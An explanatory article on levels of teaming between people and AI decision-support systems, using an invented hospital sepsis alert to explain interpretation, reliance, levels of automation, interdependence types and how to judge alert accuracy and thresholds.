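# Levels of teaming between people and AI decision-support systems, and what each level asks users to interpret

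## What is teaming with a decision-support system, and what is there to interpret?

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision for which a person remains responsible. Radiologists use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, and lenders use them to score applicants. Many now use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past cases and the model makes a prediction about the present one.

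In an invented example, a hospital ward uses software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Staff can easily miss the early signs of sepsis. The software uses each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to compute the probability that the patient will develop it in the next few hours, and posts an alert when that probability passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor, not the software, decides whether to examine the patient, draw blood or start antibiotics, and is responsible for the result.

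The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report concerned mainly with military uses, found general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge. People are legally and morally accountable for what they do, and they work better when they stay engaged. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) adds that software can apply rules consistently and keep a good log but cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should sign off on important decisions.

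It is harder for people to use their authority over a decision than to have it on paper. A nurse who clicks "accept" on every alert, for example, has the authority but isn't using it. The National Academies committee thought a person and an AI system would do better together only if the person could understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time.

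### What counts as a team

Researchers often call such arrangements human-AI teaming, which at its core means people and AI systems working interdependently toward a shared goal. Authors disagree about how much interdependence teaming requires, and by some definitions the sepsis alert doesn't qualify.

The fullest definition comes from Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. They mapped citations among recent papers, read the best-connected ones, and found "cooperation", "collaboration" and "teaming" used as synonyms, mostly without definitions. They thought the one elaborate definition they found, by Tom O'Neill and colleagues, focused on what the machine must be able to do and neglected the team, so they wrote their own. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote it as a more comprehensive successor to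 earlier attempts.

Under this definition, teaming is a process in which at least one person works with at least one AI system that has some autonomy. Each acts as a team member, contributes "unique and complementary capabilities", and depends on the others to pursue a shared goal. Their roles adapt as they work, so they have to coordinate and communicate in both directions. To do this, they need to share their intentions, maintain a common understanding of the situation, and develop shared mental models, meaning compatible ideas of how the task and the other members work. They also need trust.

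The sepsis alert fits only part of this description. Its capabilities complement the nurse's, since the software monitors every bed at once and the nurse can see that a patient looks grey and has stopped making sense. But their roles never change, the software has no model of what the nurse intends, and information flows only one way. The software is also unlikely to become more of a teammate over time. *Human-AI teaming*, a study of how team members share knowledge and speak up, notes that developers of AI certified as a medical device "freeze" the trained algorithm once it enters clinical practice, and says that a real AI teammate would need to learn on the job.

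Hughes and Habli show that much research is in the same position. They took 54 experiments whose reports used the phrase "human-AI teaming" and sorted them by who depended on whom, whether members could swap roles, who led and how information flowed. They named the largest group, with 18 studies, "AI Assistant". In one of these studies, a model proposes a label for a photograph (a church, a golf ball, a breed of terrier) and a person picks the final label. The person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision, and Hughes and Habli found it difficult to say how the AI was more than a tool. A strict reading of the definition would exclude these 18 studies, along with seven in which people and AI did the same job, such as driving cars in the video game *Rocket League*, and so had no "unique" capabilities. Together these are 25 studies, or 46% of the total. One author coded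 the studies, using categories that psychologists had devised for human teams, so another reader might get a somewhat different figure, but there would still be studies described as teaming that don't meet the definition.

Some researchers want a narrower definition of teaming that would exclude some decision-support systems. The psychologist O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, complains that people were confusing automation with teaming and wants a "line in the sand": the machine must have a degree of agency, and the others must recognise it as a member with its own role. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ten-step scale that underlies his notion of agency. A system that suggests a single option sits at step four and counts as having no autonomy. Partial autonomy starts at step five, where the computer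 carries out its suggestion once the person approves. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) draws the boundary in a similar place. It associates decision support with helping individuals do their own tasks, and teaming mainly with machines that act as equal members or support the team as a whole. The recognition test is awkward to apply, and O'Neill concedes that the studies in his review did not always establish whether participants saw the machine as a team member.

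Other papers use terms like "team" and "collaboration" far more loosely. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) models the "human-AI team" as a mathematical function. Its inputs are the case, the person's own yes-or-no judgement and the model's yes-or-no recommendation, and its output is the final decision, which the person makes. The function includes no feedback to the model. A clinical review, *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, treats collaboration as successful interaction with an adaptive system. This makes success part of the definition, so an unsuccessful interaction apparently would not count as collaboration.

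The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather drop the word "teammate". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he holds that the metaphor suggests shared agency and so blurs who is responsible, whereas "supertool" keeps control and responsibility with the person. The National Academies committee heard this objection but kept the metaphor. It acknowledged that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates, but thought the criteria were worth stating as a goal. It also denied that calling a person and a machine a team makes them equal in authority. The committee still defines a team strictly. A soldier's map is not a teammate, and several people are not a team if each reports separately to an officer and receives separate orders. By that standard, the sepsis alert would not create a team even if a human colleague had sent it.

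The label matters less to the nurse than to readers of the research, because findings about one arrangement may not hold for another that shares its name. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full and found the vocabulary of teams or collaboration in 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI, and in 20 of 23 studies of several human peers. Readers therefore can't tell much from the label about whether a study involved one person or several. It seems more useful to treat interdependence as a matter of degree, as Gonzalez and colleagues do with a spectrum from static aids, whose recommendations people accept or ignore, to systems that adjust to what people do. A sepsis alert can then be placed at the static end without debate over whether it is a team member.

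### Interpretation and explanation

Whether or not the nurse and the system count as a team, the nurse has to make sense of the number on the screen. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, argues that this involves two mental activities, interpretation and explanation, which computer scientists often treat as one. Interpretation means working out what a system's output means for the decision at hand, given its context and the user's goals. An explanation is an account of how or why the system produced that output.

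His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

The distinction is based on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people handle information. The theory holds that people store a stimulus at several levels of precision at once, from verbatim detail to a bare "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. For example, someone planning a day at the beach reduces a detailed rain forecast to "essentially no chance" or "some chance", and uses that to decide whether to go.

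Broniatowski also gives a medical example, in which a model estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial and recommends against prescribing antibiotics. An explanation could list the patient's symptoms and the weight of each, and show how they combine into the probability. An interpretation would instead be that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, may cause unpleasant side effects, and, when used needlessly, breed resistance that harms other people.

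The same gap opens on the ward. Suppose the sepsis model is a logistic regression, the type in Broniatowski's example. It multiplies each measurement $x_i$ by a weight $b_i$, adds the products to a constant $b_0$, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability:

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For a woman two days out from bowel surgery, $z$ comes to −2.0, which gives a probability of 12%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the alert fires. A nurse with the list of weights could check the arithmetic and see that pulse and temperature contributed most. That fully explains how the system computed the score, but the nurse might still not know what it means for this patient. She would also need to know whether a fast pulse and a slight fever are ordinary two days after an operation, whether 12% is high for this ward, and how the harm of a missed case compares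 with the harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

Interpretation also involves values, which explanation can leave out. Broniatowski points out that an experienced doctor might see the same 5–10% and prescribe anyway, because this patient is unusually prone to bacterial infection or because the doctor prefers to be cautious. Two competent people can therefore disagree about what to do with a number even when they fully agree on how it was produced.

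Interpreting and explaining do help each other. A surgeon who learns that pulse and temperature drove the score can recognise the normal effects of an operation and discount them, and Broniatowski accepts that people with the right expertise get meaning from mechanical detail. He objects to the assumption that detail helps everyone. He cites an experiment in which a simpler, more transparent model did not improve people's predictions and may have left them worse at correcting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. There is less evidence that interpreting and explaining are separate mental processes, and he calls the data he cites for it preliminary. Even if some details of the psychology are wrong, a tidy explanation could leave a nurse more confident but no better informed. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that explanations constructed after the fact can be incomplete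 or misleading, and that people tend to overestimate how deeply they understand things.

### Reliance and complementarity

After interpreting the system's output, the user chooses whether to follow it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, as when a doctor starts treating a patient for sepsis because of a false alarm. Under-reliance is overriding or ignoring it when it is right, as when a nurse who has dealt with six false alarms since midnight dismisses a seventh alert that is real.

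These terms classify a decision by comparing it with the correct answer, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. The nurse who dismissed the seventh alert may have had decent reasons, but the dismissal still counts as under-reliance.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose nurses alone catch 70 of 100 sepsis cases, the software alone catches 85, and nurses with the software catch 80, all with the same number of false alarms. The software has helped the nurses, but this isn't complementarity, because the software alone still does better. Gonzalez and colleagues treat complementarity as the whole point of teaming, since otherwise one could use the people or the AI alone. A nurse who follows every recommendation performs as well as the software, and one who ignores them all performs as well as before, so any joint gain depends on selective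 reliance, which means telling good advice from bad and following only the good. In their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs often fail to achieve complementarity.

### One alert, four questions

What the staff need to interpret depends on how they use the system, even when the patient and the 12% on the screen are the same.

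In the simplest form of use, called a transaction, the nurse alone decides whether to accept or dismiss the alert. To decide, the nurse needs to know roughly how often alerts at this level turn out to be real, and has to look at the patient. The patient is warm and her pulse is 104, but she is talking normally. The nurse could reasonably attribute the warmth and fast pulse to the surgery and check again in half an hour.

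In dialogue, the ward software can answer questions, so a doctor can go through the case with it. The doctor asks what raised the score and learns that it was mostly the pulse. But the patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model has no input for that. A pulse of 104 is more worrying in her than in a patient who doesn't take the drug, so the nurse's comfortable reading of it looks doubtful. The doctor now has to work out what the system has missed. The software can also point out something the doctor has missed, such as a platelet count that has been falling for two days.

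Hospitals rarely leave such an alert with one person. Suppose it also goes to the doctor's phone and to a dashboard that a rapid-response nurse watches from another floor. The ward nurse sees that the alert has gone out and assumes the doctor is on the way. The doctor assumes the ward nurse would call if it were serious, and the rapid-response nurse assumes the other two are handling it. No one may respond, even if all three read the 12% correctly. In team coordination, where several people work around one system, each person also has to know who else has seen the alert and what they are doing about it. Papers often don't report who can see the AI's output. Of the 86 that Shi and colleagues audited, only 20 did, and a reader of the other 66 could not reconstruct a mix-up like this one. They chose the papers for variety, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole field.

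Two years later, the software is part of what might be called joint practice. Nurses draw blood earlier because they expect an alert that will require it. Doctors quote the score at shift handover. The hospital has raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the newest nurses have never had to look for sepsis without the software. The question now is how the ward's way of working has changed around the system. The model's weights are the same, but it receives more blood results, taken earlier and from less obviously sick patients than those in its training data, so a score of 12% may no longer mean what it did in the first month.

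## How are the levels of teaming told apart?

In all four uses of the sepsis alert, the software informs or recommends, and a person decides. The uses differ in how closely and for how long people and software work together. Engineers have more often ranked automated systems by how much of the work and authority the machine takes over.

### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the best-known ranking of levels, designed for operators who remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone, so engineers had to divide each job between an operator and a computer.

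O'Neill's notion of agency is based on a ten-step scale. At step one, the person does everything. At steps two to four, the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At step five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At steps seven to nine, the computer acts first, and the steps differ in how much the person is told afterwards. At step ten, it acts without involving the person.

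The National Academies committee defines a level of automation as the amount of control or authority a system has over a given task. The sepsis alert, which makes a single suggestion, is at about step four. If the hospital lets the software order blood tests by itself unless the nurse cancels within ten minutes, the software moves to step six, but it and the nurse coordinate no more closely than before because they still exchange one message and one response. If the hospital instead adds a feature that lets a doctor question the score, the software stays at step four, but the exchange becomes much richer.

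Coordination can even fall as automation rises, as it does towards the top of the eight-level scale in *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts a NASA scale and tries it out on naval work with uncrewed boats. At the first level, the crew work without any automation. At the fourth, people and software both interpret the situation and rank the options, and a person normally picks one. At the eighth, "mission delegation", a person sets the goal but then can't get updates or intervene. Some US Air Force fighters have a system near that end of the range, which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It involves almost no exchange between pilot and machine, and the National Academies committee credits it with saving several lives.

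A single number also can't show that a system automates some parts of the work more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The sepsis software collects the readings and computes the probability without human help, but it only suggests what to do and plays no part in the treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it, and can give them new coordination work. On the ward, someone now has to watch for alerts and pass them on.

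Van Tuijn's team ran into the same problem. They built one interface at level four, where the software proposes tasks, and one at level six, where it carries out its preferred option and the operator can override it only after it has begun. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with a growing threat and preferred neither overall. The team then mixed the levels, so that the software gathered and sorted information largely by itself but needed approval for any action that might escalate a conflict. Two more experts tried this version, and the evaluations again favoured different levels for different stages of a decision. Four people's preferences can't show that mixing levels leads to better decisions, and the team lists a risk that operators will lose track of which mode is active.

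Critics have objected more broadly that such scales are unscientific and treat people and machines as interchangeable. In a reply reported by the National Academies committee, the researchers Kaber and Endsley argue that levels can shift during a task and give designers a systematic way to predict automation's effects on people. One such prediction, the "lumberjack effect", is that more automation improves results while everything works, but people come to depend on it and may cope worse when it fails. Kaber defends the scales but doubts how far their predictions apply to real workplaces. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do.

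Software that only informs or recommends falls within steps two to four of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, whether one nurse glances at it or a whole department has reorganised around it. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how the people and the software depend on one another.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Hughes and Habli distinguish four kinds of interdependence, following a 2012 synthesis of team classifications by Wildman and colleagues.

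In pooled interdependence, each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. A hospital would have this if the nurse and the software each scored every patient separately, the nurse never saw the software's score, and a fixed rule sent a doctor to any patient with a high score from either. In sequential interdependence, one member has to act before the next can. For example, the software posts its 12%, and then the nurse decides.

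Reciprocal interdependence is a back-and-forth between two members, as when a doctor asks what raised the score and the answer prompts another question. In intensive interdependence, all the members work as a unit. When a patient is deteriorating fast, a nurse, a doctor and a rapid-response nurse may each change their actions from minute to minute, depending on what the others report and what the software shows.

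These kinds can be roughly ordered by who has to adjust to whom. In the pooled case nobody does, in the sequential case only the later party does, in the reciprocal case both do, and in the intensive case everyone may have to adjust to everyone else. The last step fits this order less neatly than the others because reciprocal exchange is one-to-one by definition, so moving to the intensive case adds people as well as closeness.

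Adding people doesn't by itself make the work more interdependent. In one experiment, four people answered a multiple-choice quiz, decided whether to ask an AI for a suggestion, and then settled on a group answer. Hughes and Habli classed this as sequential, the same category as one person receiving one recommendation.

### What researchers have studied

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 to find experiments on "human-AI teaming", and got 552 records. The papers they discarded included 111 that used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system made up of people and AI, and gave no further information about the set-up. They also removed papers about building AI systems and papers without an experiment. This left 53 papers, one of which contained two studies.

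The review grouped the 54 studies by interdependence, roles, leadership and communication. It also recorded physical distance and lifespan, but left them out of the grouping because they were hard to apply to software. Studies with the same labels for all four characteristics form a type, and five types have at least three studies.

| Type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Can members swap roles? | Example |
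|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | No | A person estimates a house price, sees the AI's estimate and settles on a final figure |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | No | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator fly a reconnaissance mission |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | No | In a cooking game, each player can do only some of the steps and the person directs |
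| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Yes | In a combat simulation, both players collect numbered boxes in order |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Yes | Three or four people and an AI each guess a quiz answer, then the group agrees on one |

Three of the five types, including the largest, have one person and one AI, so a paper that reports only the number of members omits most of what separates these types. For example, neither player in the cooking game can finish a dish alone, but the person pricing a house can do so without the AI.

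The other 12 studies had rarer combinations of labels, such as one person teaching five drones how to move. Classified by interdependence alone, 22 of the 54 studies were sequential, 14 were reciprocal, 18 were intensive and none were pooled. The search may partly explain the lack of pooled studies, since researchers who simply combine separate human and machine judgements may not call that a team.

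Most studies of the closer forms of interdependence used games or simulations. Only one of the 18 intensive studies was set in healthcare, and it was a simulation in which four people and an AI diagnosed and treated a patient. The typology is therefore a poor guide to how often each arrangement occurs in hospitals or offices.

### Eight dimensions instead of one ladder

In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) used theory and medical studies to derive eight dimensions along which combinations of people and algorithms vary. They collected 405 papers on algorithms that support clinical decisions and selected 70 studies that tested people and algorithms together in conditions similar to real work. They found papers by following references and authors as well as by using search terms, and they concede that nobody could reproduce the selection exactly.

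The first two dimensions are who takes part and who has control. A person may have the final say over an algorithm's suggestion, decide with it as a peer, or carry out its decision. In 60 of the 70 studies one person used one algorithm, and in 49 the person had the final say. No study had people and algorithms as peers, and none combined several people with several algorithms. People and algorithms could act as peers by forming separate judgements and then voting. This is pooled interdependence, so the gap here matches the one in Hughes and Habli's sample.

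Two more dimensions are how much of the person's current task the algorithm supports and how often it does so. Software that highlights polyps during a bowel examination continuously supports nearly the whole task. In one part of a study of skin lesions, software judged only whether a lesion was malignant. It was less helpful there because the doctors also had to choose among seven diagnoses.

Another two factors are how easily the user can get more information and how much information the person and the algorithm share. In some eye screening, a human grader and an algorithm examine the same photograph, so if they disagree, at least one has misread it. The sepsis software and the nurse have different information, so they may disagree because one lacks information the other has. The nurse has to consider this before deciding that the software is wrong.

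The remaining dimensions are whether the user affects what goes into the algorithm, and whether the output covers both "yes" and "no". In one trial, a program listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerted the dispatcher. The dispatcher's questions became part of the program's input, although its designers had not intended this. Many alerts can only signal "yes". When such an alert stays silent, the user can't tell from the silence alone whether the patient is well or the software has stopped working.

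Wilson and colleagues' dimensions make any single ladder look crude, though they don't argue against ladders directly. The polyp software and the sepsis alert would both be on the lowest level, because in each case one person accepts or rejects what one system has marked. But the doctor using the polyp software decides where to point the camera, and has to judge whether the view is clear enough for the software to work. The nurse who receives the sepsis alert has no such control, and has to judge whether the software is missing something obvious at the bedside. Another system in their survey gives an eye doctor the separate results of several algorithms. The doctor has to interpret how far the results agree, a task that a reader could not infer from the number of people or the amount of conversation.

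The dimensions also do not rise and fall together. In one study, the number of people was high because several clinicians discussed a decision in a meeting, but the algorithm's share of the task was very low because it supplied only a small, occasional input. With the sepsis alerts in the survey, hospitals sent the signal to several people, but often one person acted on it and the others only watched. In two hospitals, staff created a dedicated role for the first response, and the alert's success then depended heavily on how they had organised the steps after that response.

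A list of dimensions has drawbacks too. Wilson and colleagues divide each dimension into two to four positions, which gives 10,368 possible combinations for 70 studies. Few combinations would ever have enough studies for a reader to draw conclusions. The list can also show that two arrangements differ in information and timing, but not which one requires more of the user. A ladder loses detail, but it groups studies into a few sets large enough to compare and puts those sets in an order that a reader can test against the evidence.

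The list is also incomplete. Wilson and colleagues call their choice of eight dimensions somewhat arbitrary and say they lack a robust way to separate positions within a dimension. They left out whether the person or the algorithm gives an opinion first, and how explanations sway the user, because the studies in realistic settings had too little evidence on either. Their measure of timing covers a fairly short stretch of work, such as a clinic session, and none of the eight dimensions covers use over years.

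### A working order of four levels

Transaction, dialogue, team coordination and joint practice form a simple ladder that draws on these other schemes. The order is provisional, not an established scale. The levels differ in how much people and the AI system depend on each other and how long they work together.

The first three levels differ in their type of interdependence. A transaction is sequential, because the system gives an output and the person responds to it. A dialogue is reciprocal, because each side's contribution depends on the other's last one. In team coordination, several people depend on one another as well as on the system. Their work may be intensive, as when they treat a deteriorating patient, or it may pass from one person to the next. No level covers pooled interdependence, in which a rule combines the judgements, because nobody has to interpret the system's output before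 giving their own judgement.

Duration sets joint practice apart, and the other schemes hardly capture it. Hughes and Habli did record whether a team was short-lived or long-term, and they labelled 20 of their 54 studies "long term". But the label means that the task would be part of a continuing job in real life, not that anyone observed people using the system for a long time.

Some evidence suggests that duration matters. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on decision support and found that studies of interface design mostly covered a single session. They also cite long-term field evidence, from interviews about logistics planning, of two effects that a single-session experiment could not have detected. Trust grew as the system became part of daily work and reduced the workload, but frequent updates weakened trust even when the system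 still performed acceptably.

The table gives typical cases, and the time spans are only rough guides.

| Level | What is exchanged | Who takes part | How long it lasts | What must be interpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | One output, then acceptance, change or rejection | One person and one system | One decision, often seconds or minutes | What the output means for this case, and how likely it is to be wrong |
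| Dialogue | Questions, reasons, corrections and revised outputs | One person and one system | One case, over several turns | Which reasons apply to this case, and what the person or the system has missed |
| Team coordination | The system's output, and messages between people about it | Several people and at least one system | A shift, an operation or an emergency | Who has seen the output, what each person takes it to mean, and who is acting on it |
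| Joint practice | Feedback, training, changed routines and standards, and software updates | A department or profession, with managers and developers | Months or years | How skills, data and working habits have changed, and whether the output still means what it used to |

The last column is the main reason for ordering the levels. The National Academies committee lists several things that make a system understandable: the reasons for its behaviour, its capabilities and limits, its ability to handle the present situation, and the ways it might err. A nurse who gets one number and has half a minute can use only some of these, chiefly a general sense of when the software goes wrong. A doctor in a dialogue with the system can ask for its reasons and check them against the patient's condition.

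A team needs shared awareness as well as a good understanding of the system. The committee uses a standard definition of shared awareness, the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. By that definition, a rapid-response nurse's perfect understanding of the score doesn't add to the team's awareness if the ward nurse is the one who must act and hasn't heard about it.

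One can place a real case by asking what would change the right response to the output. If the person can decide from a single output and what they already know about the case, it is a transaction. If the answer to a further question could change the decision, and the system can provide that answer, it is a dialogue. A dialogue doesn't have to use words. One medical tool in Wilson and colleagues' survey, for example, lets a doctor explore and refine an algorithm's results before deciding. If the right response depends on what a colleague has seen or done, the people are coordinating as a team. If a newcomer would misread the output without knowing how the department has come to use it, the system has become part of a joint practice.

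These tests classify a particular use of the software, not the software itself. The same sepsis alert can be a transaction when a nurse dismisses it and a matter for the whole team later, when the patient's blood pressure drops. Many published studies don't report who could see the output, so they can be hard to classify. Regulators of aviation and medical devices have their own classes for other purposes.

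A higher level isn't necessarily better, and it need not include all the levels below it. Three people can coordinate around an alert that none of them can question. A ward can use one-shot alerts for ten years without anyone having a dialogue with the software. That is a joint practice made up of transactions, and the staff still need to know how their skills and the meaning of the alert have changed over those ten years.

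## What must a user judge when the system gives a single answer?

In a transaction, the software shows the nurse only the 12%, and she can't ask it anything. She has to get any other information she needs from the patient or from what ward staff already know about the alerts.

### What the score refers to

The score may not be a probability. The invented hospital's model outputs one, but Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, supplies a model used at hundreds of US hospitals that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model's second version silently during 198,494 hospital visits and warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold.

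Whether a sepsis alert is correct also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three definitions, used for clinical research, hospital quality reporting and public-health surveillance. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged visits met the research definition, which the model was trained to predict. The quality-reporting definition was met by 6.8% and the surveillance definition by 5.9%.

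The research definition also depends on what staff do. A visit counts as sepsis only if the patient shows organ dysfunction and staff have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the Epic model in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They point out that the definition misses any sepsis that nobody treated. The model therefore partly predicts whether a doctor will suspect an infection.

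The nurse also needs to know what period the score covers. In Wong and colleagues' data, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who developed it at any point during their hospital stay. The 12-hour figure matters more to a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a medication round.

### How often an alert is right

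Suppose the ward's software monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, is 90%. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. Of the 135 alerts, 40 are right:

$$\frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\%$$

This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is easy to confuse with the 80% or the 90%, but neither of those figures gives the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis. That chance also depends on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of all patients who have the condition:

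$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds. An alert from this software multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.80/0.10, or 8. Before the alert, the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. After it, they are 8 to 19, which is again about 30%. If sepsis is rare, the odds stay low even when multiplied by 8.

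| Patients with sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A user can also learn from the absence of an alert. At 5% prevalence, 865 patients trigger no alert and 10 of them have sepsis, so an unflagged patient has a risk of about 1%.

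Telephone triage is a real example of low prevalence. *Predicting sepsis-related mortality and ICU admissions from telephone triage information* evaluated a possible alert for people with an infection who call an out-of-hours family doctor service. The alert would catch 82% of those who later had a serious sepsis-related outcome, but only 4.6% of alerts would be correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of correct sepsis alerts in hospital emergency departments has ranged from 5.8% to 54%.

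The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant as prevalence changes, but in practice they may vary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by those over 69. If the model's overall sensitivity and specificity had applied to both groups, about 3% of alerts would have been right for the younger patients and 27% for the older ones. The actual figures were 23% and 14%. The model rarely flagged younger patients without sepsis, but it flagged about a third of older patients without it, perhaps because older people often have abnormal readings for other reasons. A nurse on a geriatric ward who adjusted only for prevalence would expect about twice as many alerts to be right as actually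 were.

The figure also depends on what one counts. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of alerts were right, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, only 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it leaves out any false alarms earlier in that patient's stay. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it counts a score several times if it stays high all afternoon.

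Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for this reason. In the same study, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one left the model barely better than chance at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. An early false alarm can mute a correct alert a few hours later.

### What the threshold implies

Someone at the hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of their four health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though all four had tuned the model to their own past patients. With those settings, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta, so a nurse who changed hospitals would have to relearn what a given score meant.

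A threshold also reflects a view about which mistake is worse. Suppose the score is an accurate probability $p$, a missed case does harm $M$, and a false alarm does harm $F$. Raising the alert is worthwhile when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, so the threshold should be

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

At the invented ward's threshold of 10%, a missed case therefore counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold may be reasonable if an alert sends a nurse to the bedside, but it may be too low if an alert leads to a course of antibiotics, because a false alarm then does more harm. The nurse can accept the alert as a reason to look at the patient but not as a reason to start treatment.

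The threshold also explains why this patient's risk can be 12% when 30% of alerts are correct. The 30% is an average over all alerts, including those with very high scores, and her score only just passed the threshold. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 12% is the better estimate for her. If the software showed only "sepsis alert" and no score, the nurse would have to use 30% as a starting estimate.

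### When the patient falls outside the model's range

Some limits are known in advance. Epic advises against using its model's scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, depending on the health system. A low score in that hour should not reassure the user if the blood count is missing. Dutta and colleagues found that the model separated patients with and without sepsis well in emergency departments, less well on ordinary wards and least well in intensive care. They think this is because most intensive-care patients already have abnormal readings, which leaves the model less to distinguish them by.

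A hospital could print these limits beside the score, but it can't list every fact that might make the score wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's mistake. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The surgical patient's use of a beta-blocker, which slowed the heart, is the same kind of fact.

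Almost every patient is unusual in some way, so users who overrode the software each time they noticed something unusual would throw away good advice. The definitions in Campagner and colleagues imply that people who keep their answer whenever they and the AI agree do better than the AI alone only if they correct its errors more often than they overrule it when it is right.

### Why explaining the score is not enough

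Suppose the software adds that pulse and temperature contributed most to the score. That explanation could be true for all 40 patients with sepsis and all 95 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right depends on how many patients with such scores have sepsis where the software is used. If the hospital moved the software from the ward to a clinic where 1% of patients have sepsis, an identical patient would get the same explanation, but the share of alerts that were right would fall from 30% to 7%, assuming sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

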